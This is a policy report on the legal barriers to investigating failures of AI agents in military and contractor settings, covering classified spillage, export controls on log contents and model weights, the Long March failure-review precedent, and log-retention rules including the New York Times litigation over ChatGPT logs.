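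Compilation matters more as an investigation grows. One work order reveals little, but a year of them could show how much each aircraft flies and how many engines are waiting for parts. Investigators want many entries so they can check whether the agent made the same error elsewhere. Even the check of 100 random releases suggested earlier, which needs only part numbers and times, might require a security review, though a small random sample would reveal much less about the fleet than a complete list.

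A contractor's employees have no authority to make an original classification. If they create something they believe should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. An investigation could therefore wait a month for a decision on a spreadsheet that its own staff compiled. People with authorised access can challenge a classification they think is wrong, and the order requires agencies to offer an impartial review and protect challengers from retaliation. This process is open to a cleared investigator but not to someone who has never seen the log.

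### When a secret enters the wrong system

The government approves an AI system only for information up to a certain level. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on 31 August for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Anyone who pasted a Secret flight record into this approved chatbot would still cause what security officials call a spillage.

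The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems, explains how to respond to a spill in its *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008). Staff first notify the owner of the information and the security managers. They contain the spill, and a team then investigates what leaked, how it travelled, where it is now and who could read it. The instruction lists several ways to clean up, with very different effects on evidence. The least harmful to an investigation is to relabel the storage device at the higher classification level and move it to a suitable place, which leaves the log intact. Staff may also delete the spilled text, erase the operating system and all data files, or give up the device.

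Suppose the contractor's agent was approved only for unclassified work, and someone put the Secret flight record into its document store by mistake. The record would then appear in the agent's context, probably in its chain of thought, and in any backups of the log. If technicians erased the affected log entries, they would also erase the copy of the engine table that the agent used. The table was never classified, and it is the record most likely to show whether the agent had the old limits. A complete wipe could also destroy the search software and its settings, so investigators couldn't test whether the software was still returning old tables.

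This loss can be avoided under the rules. CNSS tells staff to consider preserving evidence and requires the investigating team to ask whether anyone is handling the spilled information as evidence. If the spill happened in space that an agency controls, the agency normally does not have to wipe the system until the equipment leaves its control, though it may overwrite the affected data sooner so that people can go back to work. A contractor's own building or a commercial data centre may not qualify for this delay, so it is often safest for the investigation if the agency takes custody of the drives.

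A companion CNSS policy also requires organisations to contain spills in a way that preserves evidence. In a guide for senior leaders, DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, gives the purposes as damage assessment, risk assessment, law enforcement and counterintelligence. Investigating AI failures is not on the list, so technicians might keep the flight record and the names of everyone who could open it, but discard the model version and the old engine table. An AI investigator needs to tell them what else to keep before the cleaning starts.

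Copies may also be hard to find. Eric Ahmadi, a software engineer, and his co-authors warn that someone who queries a language model that has processed controlled information may receive material they have no right to see. The clean-up team therefore has to trace the model's later answers as well as the original file. Logs that survive the clean-up can still be lost through ordinary disposal. In February 2026, the NSA issued a manual on routinely wiping storage devices before agencies discard or recycle them, and an old log drive could be wiped this way before anyone notices a failure.

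Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) reports that in 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. Four officials told Politico that none of the files were classified. Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, blocked for its other employees. Uploading the files set off automatic warnings, and senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

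Even the dates are in dispute. Politico's sources placed several of the warnings in the first week of August, while CISA said that Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July. The times of the sensor alerts or the account's chat history could probably settle this. There is no sign that anyone destroyed records, but OpenAI would have held some of the relevant ones, outside the government's direct control. If the files had been classified, CNSS's instruction would also have covered OpenAI's systems, though only "to the extent practical" unless a contract required OpenAI to comply.

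### Commercial models on classified networks

Commercial models now run inside the government's secret networks. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that it was the first leading AI company to deploy its models there, and gave intelligence analysis as one use (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection on 1 May, and added Oracle hours later.

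After a failure, an investigator would need to know who keeps the logs on classified networks, what the developer can see, and whether its staff are allowed to help. The companies have publicly answered only some of these questions, and their arrangements differ.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models and cannot control or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. If so, Anthropic would have no activity log to hand over. It could explain how it trained the model and perhaps test the same version on invented inputs, but the government or its contractors would have to supply the record of what happened.

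OpenAI describes a closer relationship in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models run only in the cloud, it says, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. This software includes classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of use. OpenAI says the arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its software must process at least some of what users send or receive. OpenAI also has cleared engineers working with the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They could be very useful after an incident because they know the model and may already have permission to enter the building. But OpenAI does not state who stores the prompts and outputs, for how long, or whether its cleared staff may read them for an investigation.

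Congress has had trouble getting such details. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the eight contracts except that they permit "lawful operational use". She requested their full text and asked whether the military uses AI to select targets and how it checks the targeting information AI produces. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. Warren wrote that the military had used AI in the war in Iran, but she did not identify a strike or failure in which AI was at fault. Her questions concern contracts and policy, so they do not show how a military inquiry would treat classified AI logs.

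### The Anthropic ruling and help from developers

In September 2026 a court had to consider how much a supplier's influence over its own model should worry the military. The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

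The government argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems endangered national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A month earlier, a judge in another court had sided with Anthropic over a separate designation under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

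The ruling concerns the department's power to exclude a supplier under a 2018 procurement law, and it does not forbid developers to help with investigations. The Pentagon also appears to accept some developer influence. It included OpenAI in the May agreements, and OpenAI says it runs and updates safety software inside a classified deployment. That is more continuing control than Anthropic says it ever had. The government's objection to Anthropic was about both influence over the model and a disagreement over how the military could use it.

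Still, the decision gives cautious officials a reason to keep developers at a distance, which could make failures harder to explain. Developers usually know the most about the system factors that Ezell and colleagues describe, such as training and changes between versions. A developer with a live connection to the model can also examine a fault soon after it occurs, but the same connection might let the developer alter or disable the model. Investigators can reduce this conflict by letting developers read data from the system in use without being able to change it. Cleared developer staff could study copies of the log and the model on an isolated government computer. That would address the worry about sabotage, but a developer may still have an interest in blaming the operator.

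Excluding a supplier can also take away the model that an investigator needs to test. If the maintenance agent had run on Claude, the contractor would have had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work by early September. An investigator arriving in October could still read a well-kept log, but would need permission to rerun the model to see how often the agent repeats its mistake.

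## When does showing a log to an investigator count as an export?

Even if the contractor removed the Secret flight record from the maintenance log, it still could not share the rest freely. The table of engine limits is unclassified, but US export law restricts it as technical data because it helps people maintain a military aircraft. Showing the table to a foreign investigator counts as an export, even on a screen in the contractor's own office.

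### The two sets of US rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive military items. According to the Bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR do not cover items that only the State Department controls. The contractor therefore has to find out which regulations cover its engine, and parts for military engines can fall under either set.

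Under the ITAR, technical data is information needed to design, make, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a military item. The definition leaves out general principles taught in schools, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what an item is for. The EAR's equivalent term is "technology".

A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled information by inspecting something, or receives it in speech or writing. Showing a log on a screen or reading out the engine limits over the telephone can be a release. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export and needs the same permission as an export to that person's country.

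US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum count as US persons, and everyone else is a "foreign person". To determine a foreign person's nationality, the EAR use their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country where they have ever held citizenship or currently hold permanent residency. If an engineer grew up as a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian, showing her the table would be an export to Canada under the EAR. Under the ITAR it would also be an export to China, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China.

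### Which parts of a log export law may control

An activity log mixes material that people and tools supplied, text that the model wrote, and details that reveal how the agent works. Export law may treat each differently.

| Part of the log | In the maintenance case | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Table of engine limits | Technical data |
| Inputs | Flight record | Classified, and perhaps technical data as well |
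| Inputs | Work order showing 350 hours | Probably not technical data by itself |
| Model's text | "Profile A, so the limit is 400" | Probably technical data, because it gives a limit |
| Model's text | Order to release the part | Not technical data |
| Details of the agent | System prompt and model version | Usually uncontrolled, unless the prompt contains technical data |
| Details of the agent | Source code of the scaffolding | Depends on what the code does |

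The inputs are the clearest case, because a document remains technical data when someone pastes it into a prompt. Any passage in which the model repeats it is also technical data.

The law is less settled when the model writes something new. Suppose the agent had combined several published manuals into a procedure for making worn parts last longer. The definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, so a useful procedure would probably qualify even if a model wrote it. But the contractor could argue that the agent had only rearranged public information. Neither regime has a special definition for a model's output.

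It is even harder to decide whether the agent's errors are technical data. Suppose the agent used the old table, which gave a limit of 400 hours for profile B instead of the current 320. An investigator could argue that the old limit is not technical data because nobody needs a wrong limit to maintain an engine, but it still indicates roughly how long the part lasts. A cautious company will probably treat the whole passage as controlled, so a foreign investigator couldn't see the agent's mistakes, which are the part of the log that matters most.

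Export rules are clearer for telemetry, the readings that a spacecraft sends back. A rule in the Federal Register (2014) removed telemetry from the ITAR's definition of technical data, and the EAR exclude it too. Activity logs have no such exclusion. Excluding everything in a log would be a mistake, because a log can contain entire engineering documents, but the government could reasonably exempt times, version numbers and the names of the tools an agent called.

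### Model weights and the letter to Anthropic

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. They don't appear in an activity log, but an investigator may need them to rerun an incident without the developer's help.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models to the Commerce list, under the entry 4E091. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights are already widely available, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce formally rescinded it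 on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Commerce list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, but Commerce can still restrict a particular company's models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department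 terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented because it extended rules about transferring technology to merely using a model. During the shutdown, an evaluator could not have rerun either model to test an explanation, whatever its staff's nationality. It is less clear whether a foreign investigator could have read an old log of the models' answers, since reading saved text is different from using a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check its wording.

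### Loral, Hughes and the Long March rockets

The main precedent for treating a failure investigation as an export comes from the space industry. Three Chinese Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed between 1992 and 1996. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox later examined what American engineers had told China about the causes.

Hughes had built the satellites lost in 1992 and January 1995. Its engineers investigated both failures and concluded that the rocket had caused them. They gave the Chinese side technical information about the rocket, including deficiencies in its fairing, the nose section that shields the satellite during ascent. The committee concluded that this had led to improvements in Chinese rockets and ballistic missiles. The Chinese government denied this and said it had not reinforced the fairing.

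The third failure led to a much more formal review. On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Loral, crashed 22 seconds after launch and destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates were about 100. The Chinese launch company blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that tracks which way the rocket is pointing. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover further launches, so the company invited a Loral vice-president to chair one. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz, and retired experts from other firms.

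The reviewers met in Palo Alto from 22 to 24 April and in Beijing on 30 April and 1 May. They studied design details from the Chinese engineers and objected that the broken wire did not adequately explain the telemetry. Their roughly 200-page report named two other possible locations for the fault and recommended testing all three explanations. Loral faxed a draft to the Chinese company on 7 May and the final version on 10 May, and no US official had reviewed either.

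Neither of Loral's licences for the launch covered a failure investigation, and the committee found that the company had known this from the start. Its licences for two other launches, received in January and February, specifically ruled out any discussion of rocket failure analysis. A Defense Department export analyst learned of the review from an article in the trade paper *Space News*, and the government ordered both companies to stop before a third round of meetings planned for June.

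By then the reviewers' advice had reached Chinese engineers. They ran the tests, abandoned the broken-wire theory and traced the failure to a power amplifier in the unit's follow-up frame, one of the two places the reviewers had suggested.

US agencies disagreed about how much the review had helped China find the true cause. The Defense Department judged that the review had very likely led China to it, and that the companies had committed "a serious export control violation" by performing a defence service without a licence. A defence service is help with a military item, such as advice or training, that a US person gives to a foreign one. In 1998 a team from several agencies concluded that China may have found the cause sooner because of the report. Loral said its staff had acted in good faith and any harm to US interests appeared minimal. Hughes maintained that its employees' part in the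 review had involved no unauthorised export.

The 1998 team worried most about China's exposure to Western diagnostic methods, which could make all its missiles and rockets more reliable. The Chinese engineers already knew the design of their own guidance unit, but the reviewers showed them how to test competing explanations against the evidence. An AI investigator does the same.

The Cox committee unanimously approved its classified report on 30 December 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, lists the settlements that followed. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million civil penalty in early 2003. Lockheed Martin had settled a separate case for $13 million in 2000.

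### The rule for launch failures

In 1998, before any of the companies had settled, Congress passed a defence law that returned the licensing of satellite exports to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999. On 22 March, the department published a rule on launch failures, 22 CFR 124.15.

US persons need express approval before they take part in investigating a failed launch from a foreign country, even if they had a licence to export the satellite (State Department, 2023). Defense Department officials must monitor all the investigation's activities, and the company must reimburse the cost and notify the department in advance of every meeting with the foreign parties. Companies also can't use any licensing exemption to send technical data abroad to satisfy an insurer, which closes the route that the insurers' demands had opened in 1996.

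Monitoring depends on a technology transfer control plan. *Technology Transfer Control Plan (TTCP)*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), describes the plan as the company's procedures for complying with its licence conditions. DTSA's *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021) expanded the security measures for foreign visitors and personal electronic devices.

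No equivalent rule covers AI failures, and 22 CFR 124.15 would apply to an AI agent only if the agent were part of a failed launch. But the ITAR's general controls on technical data and defence services don't depend on a launch. If an agent helps run a weapon, an American who explains its failure to a foreign operator may need a licence even if every document came from the operator's side, as the design details did in Beijing.

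### Three readers of the maintenance log

Assume that the engine is on the Munitions List, so the ITAR apply, and that three people want to read the log.

The first is a US citizen. She needs no export licence to read the engine table in the United States, because giving technical data to a US person there is not an export. To read the flight record, she must have a clearance and a need to know. She would also need an export licence or an exemption to take the log to London on a laptop. If she gave it to an AI tool to analyse, as METR's team did with OpenAI's transcripts, she would have to know where the tool's servers are and whether foreign staff can read what she sends. Her published report would have to leave out the engine limits, since foreigners could read it.

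A foreign national who works for a US evaluator can read the engine table if she has a green card, because she then counts as a US person. Otherwise the contractor needs a licence to show it to her, even though her employer is American, and will almost certainly be refused one if she has ever been a Chinese citizen. Without a licence, she could still work from a reduced log containing the instructions, the release order, and the edition number and date of the table. She could then identify an old table as the cause. If the table was current, she would need a colleague with access to the full log to find the agent's error.

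The third reader works for a foreign regulator. Suppose an allied air force flies the same aircraft, and its safety regulator wants to know whether the air force's engines are at risk. Sending the regulator the table would be an ordinary export, and explaining the failure could be a defence service, for which the State Department normally requires a technical assistance agreement. The ITAR exempt some maintenance work for allied forces, but the text in the legal database Lexaris excludes "engineering analysis" from the data that may accompany that work, and a report on why the agent failed could well count as engineering analysis. The treaty arrangements that let foreign states take part in civil air accident inquiries do not cover military aircraft.

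Getting access to the log might be easier for the regulator if the engine were on the Commerce list, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has a licence exception for agencies of cooperating governments. But someone would still need to check which of the regulator's people were allowed to read it. Under the EAR, showing technology to an employee from a third country can be a deemed re-export. The exemptions for such employees cover only permanent and regular staff, so an outside expert hired for a single case might not qualify.

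The contractor would probably do best to answer the regulator's question without sending the log. It could tell the regulator to check any release decision made before a given date, which would reveal no limits. However, the regulator could not verify the contractor's explanation, and if the contractor had wrongly blamed an old table, the regulator would recheck the wrong parts.

### Encrypted logs and their keys

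Both regimes let companies send or store encrypted data abroad without a licence, under 15 CFR 734.18 for the EAR and 22 CFR 120.54 for the ITAR. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), a rule of 26 December 2019, added the ITAR version. The data must be unclassified, the encryption must meet a set standard, and nobody may intentionally store the data in certain countries, including China. The encryption must also be end-to-end, which means the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.

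Suppose the contractor removes the Secret flight record, encrypts the rest of the log and stores it with a cloud company in Ireland, keeping the only key. This is not an export. Even if the company's Irish staff can open the file, they see only scrambled text, so they receive no technical data.

The contractor would lose this protection if it gave the cloud company the key to let it search the log. The company would then be a third party with the means of decryption, so the encryption would no longer count as end-to-end and the storage in Ireland would become an export. Giving the key to a neutral custodian could cause the same problem, though splitting the key so that no single holder can decrypt the log might avoid it.

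Giving a foreign investigator the key to an encrypted log may also count as an export. Both regimes treat keys and passwords as access information. Under the EAR, anyone who hands over access information knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as they would to hand over the data itself. So if the contractor emailed a password to a foreign evaluator who already had the encrypted log, it could be exporting everything in the file. Under the ITAR, the intended recipient must also be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data, according to the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

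These exemptions work well for archives but much less well for an agent in use. A commercial model can ordinarily process only readable text, so the provider's computers have to decrypt each prompt first. A contractor that uses an outside provider therefore can't rely on encryption alone and has to keep the processing in the United States and away from foreign staff. Once the task is over, the contractor can encrypt the log and preserve it while the government considers a licence, so a slow decision need not mean losing the evidence.

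### The experts these rules exclude

Critics argue that export controls keep out people whose help the country needs. The June letter to Anthropic is a good example, since it covered employees who presumably knew the models well. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that US laboratories can protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers by vetting foreign researchers according to risk. Their argument about recruitment applies at least as well to investigations, which need a few specialists for a short time.

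The EAR already take this approach in one place. An organisation outside the United States may, under certain conditions, show controlled technology to an employee from a third country after screening the employee for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo. Under this rule, nationality does not by itself prohibit access. The government could extend similar screening to foreign investigators inside the United States, with a plan for what each may read. The ITAR would be harder to change in this way because they count past citizenships.

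Defenders of the controls can answer that failure analysis teaches people how to build the thing that failed. The Long March case supports them, since the review helped the rocket's builder correct its diagnosis, and a more reliable rocket can also mean a more reliable missile. The Congressional Research Service notes that China reported 28 consecutive successful launches after the three failures, but this is weak evidence that the review caused the improvement. The Chinese engineers might have found the fault themselves, and they were improving their quality control anyway. The timing of the tests is better evidence, since China changed its diagnosis only after the reviewers suggested where else to look.

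But in the Long March case, American experts were helping a foreign manufacturer repair its own rocket. A foreign specialist who joined a US investigation of the maintenance agent would be helping an American contractor, and could do much of the work without seeing the engine limits. The risk would be greater if the agent guided missiles and investigators were trying to find out why they missed, because the explanation would show how to make a missile more accurate. Licensing officials should therefore consider what a foreign investigator could build or repair after learning the cause, which is very little if the cause was a document search that returned an old table.

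## What do privacy law and deletion rules leave for an investigator?

An investigator with every clearance and export licence may still find that the log has been deleted. Many systems delete records on a schedule, and the default periods can be short. Microsoft's sign-in and audit logs for AI agents expire after seven to 30 days unless the customer sends them elsewhere, according to *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026). If an inspector in the maintenance case found the engine part six weeks after its release, records on this schedule would already be gone. Operators often cite privacy as the reason for deleting early, but privacy law usually allows them to keep evidence for longer than 30 days.

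### European rules on deleting and keeping logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations handle information about identifiable people. They may handle only the personal data they need for their purpose (data minimisation), and they may not keep it in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no number of days, so each organisation has to choose a period and justify it. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim.

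Suppose the contractor in the maintenance case overhauls engines in Germany. The GDPR would normally protect the mechanic's name on the work order, but not the engine table, which isn't about a person. If the contractor's software can delete only whole log entries, deleting the name will also delete the table. The contractor could avoid this by storing the name separately, deleting it early and keeping the rest of the entry for longer.

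The EU's AI Act adds a duty to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the operator. (The Act calls them the "provider" and the "deployer".)

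Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs by setting a different period. Article 12 requires a system to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it doesn't list prompts, retrieved documents or chains of thought. An operator might therefore keep a lawful log that shows when the system rejected an applicant but not the text that led to the rejection.

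These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also leaves out systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the maintenance agent.

### Zero data retention and what it leaves behind

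Under a zero data retention arrangement, the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. This appeals to customers with secrets, because a provider can't leak or hand over text that it doesn't have. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, points out that the exceptions vary by provider and service. They commonly cover text that safety software flags as abuse, features that depend on stored files or conversations, and data that the law requires the provider to keep. An investigator should ask about all of these, although an abuse filter is unlikely to flag a mistake about an engine table.

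The arrangement binds only the provider, so the contractor's scaffolding can still save each prompt and answer. The chain of thought is harder to save because some developers show their customers only a summary of it. If the provider deletes the original, investigators have at most the summary, which may not show the mistake.

US prosecutors now have instructions to examine such choices. On 3 December 2026 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, issued a memorandum on companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance for evaluating these companies' compliance programmes, which prosecutors consider when they decide whether to charge a company. Blanche told prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and what the AI system did. They should also ask whether choices such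 as zero data retention are reasonable given the risks of the use, whether the company kept other evidence, whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure", as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). A company that keeps no logs does not break the law by ignoring the memorandum, and prosecutors may still credit a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. In practice, companies have a reason to write down why they chose zero data retention and what they kept instead. The contractor could plausibly say that it didn't want a provider to store technical data, but this would be much more convincing if it had kept its own log.

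Robinson leaves open how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted records to comply with privacy law. The guidance also matters only when prosecutors suspect an offence. Many AI failures, probably including the faulty engine release, involve no suspected offence.

Federal agencies have separate rules for their own use of AI. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that material from an AI platform may or may not be a federal record, depending on circumstances such as whether the agency relies on it to make a decision. Agencies may destroy "intermediary" records as soon as they have created the next record. If the US Air Force ran the maintenance agent, the order to release the part would probably be a record, but staff might treat the chain of thought as intermediary and delete it once the order existed. *Federal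 Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies that create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The longest public dispute over keeping AI logs arose from copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles.

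In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could segregate some of the data (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. She observed that OpenAI had still not indicated whether it had taken any steps to preserve the data, or even whether it could (Law360, *OpenAI*).

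The order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, which lets their software use its models. OpenAI had previously kept these for 30 days, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI told API customers with zero data retention agreements that the order did not affect them. A court order to stop deleting records can't recover text that the company never stored.

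The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete those chats, according to Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. If so, the surviving chats would understate how often people did this. The same bias could affect an investigation of an AI failure if the people responsible could delete their own prompts. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to preserve chats and pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already set aside.

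By then the two sides were arguing about what OpenAI had to hand over. In May 2025 the publishers had asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes how the argument narrowed to a random sample of 20 million, which left out business and API customers and ran from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample therefore contained no chats written while the preservation order was in force.

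OpenAI objected to producing the whole sample. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, the company claimed that 99.99 per cent of the logs were irrelevant, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) proposed to find these with n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a chat shares with a known text. The publishers, writing as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

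Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. She accepted that chats without the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies on a US rule that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties may use the evidence. Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026 and held that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

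AI investigators have good reason to share Wang's doubts about letting a company select the relevant logs. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the transcripts OpenAI first selected left out most of the relevant activity. A search for known text also can't find a failure that nobody has described yet.

OpenAI says it masked private information before complying and used access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text. She postponed a decision on the publishers' request for sanctions.

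In a fuller request filed on 9 July, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that some deletions continued after the preservation order. They also allege that it replaced millions of the logs they had asked for and masked so much of the sample that it became "unusable". Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the publishers' count at about 19 billion automatic redactions. That would be roughly 950 per conversation, far more than masking names and addresses alone could plausibly require.

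The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. They also want the jury told of that finding and OpenAI to pay their costs. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for their replies by 17 July. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no ruling on the request.

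A random sample is suited to estimating how often ChatGPT copied the publishers' work, but it would rarely help someone who needs to explain a single failure. If OpenAI had tens of billions of logs, a sample of 20 million would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of including any particular conversation. An incident investigator needs the log of the conversation in which the failure occurred, and someone to save it before the deletion date.

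### Phone records the NSA could store but not use

In 2014 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises US intelligence surveillance, had to decide what to do when privacy rules require destroying evidence. The NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. The court's privacy rules required the NSA to destroy each record within five years. But several groups were suing to stop the programme, and the records might show whose data the NSA had collected.

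In February the Justice Department asked the court to let the NSA keep the older records for the lawsuits, in a form that its analysts could not use. Judge Reggie Walton refused on 7 March. He wrote that no other court had ordered the NSA to keep these records, and that the government had not shown that the need for them in the lawsuits outweighed the privacy of the people in them. Three days later Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California who was hearing two of the lawsuits, ordered the government not to destroy the records, which left the NSA under contradictory court orders.

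On 12 March, Walton resolved the conflict by letting the NSA keep the records past five years while the California court considered the matter, but barring intelligence analysts from searching or using them for any purpose. Technical staff could handle the records only to keep them intact and meet the duty to preserve them. Any other use needed the surveillance court's permission.

Walton had made his first decision without knowing that lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had told the Justice Department in February that they believed an earlier preservation order already covered the records. The department did not tell him, and he criticised it for this on 21 March. A promise to preserve evidence also needs checking. In 2018 Politico reported that the NSA had destroyed other surveillance data, collected between 2001 and 2007, that it had pledged to keep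 for pending lawsuits.

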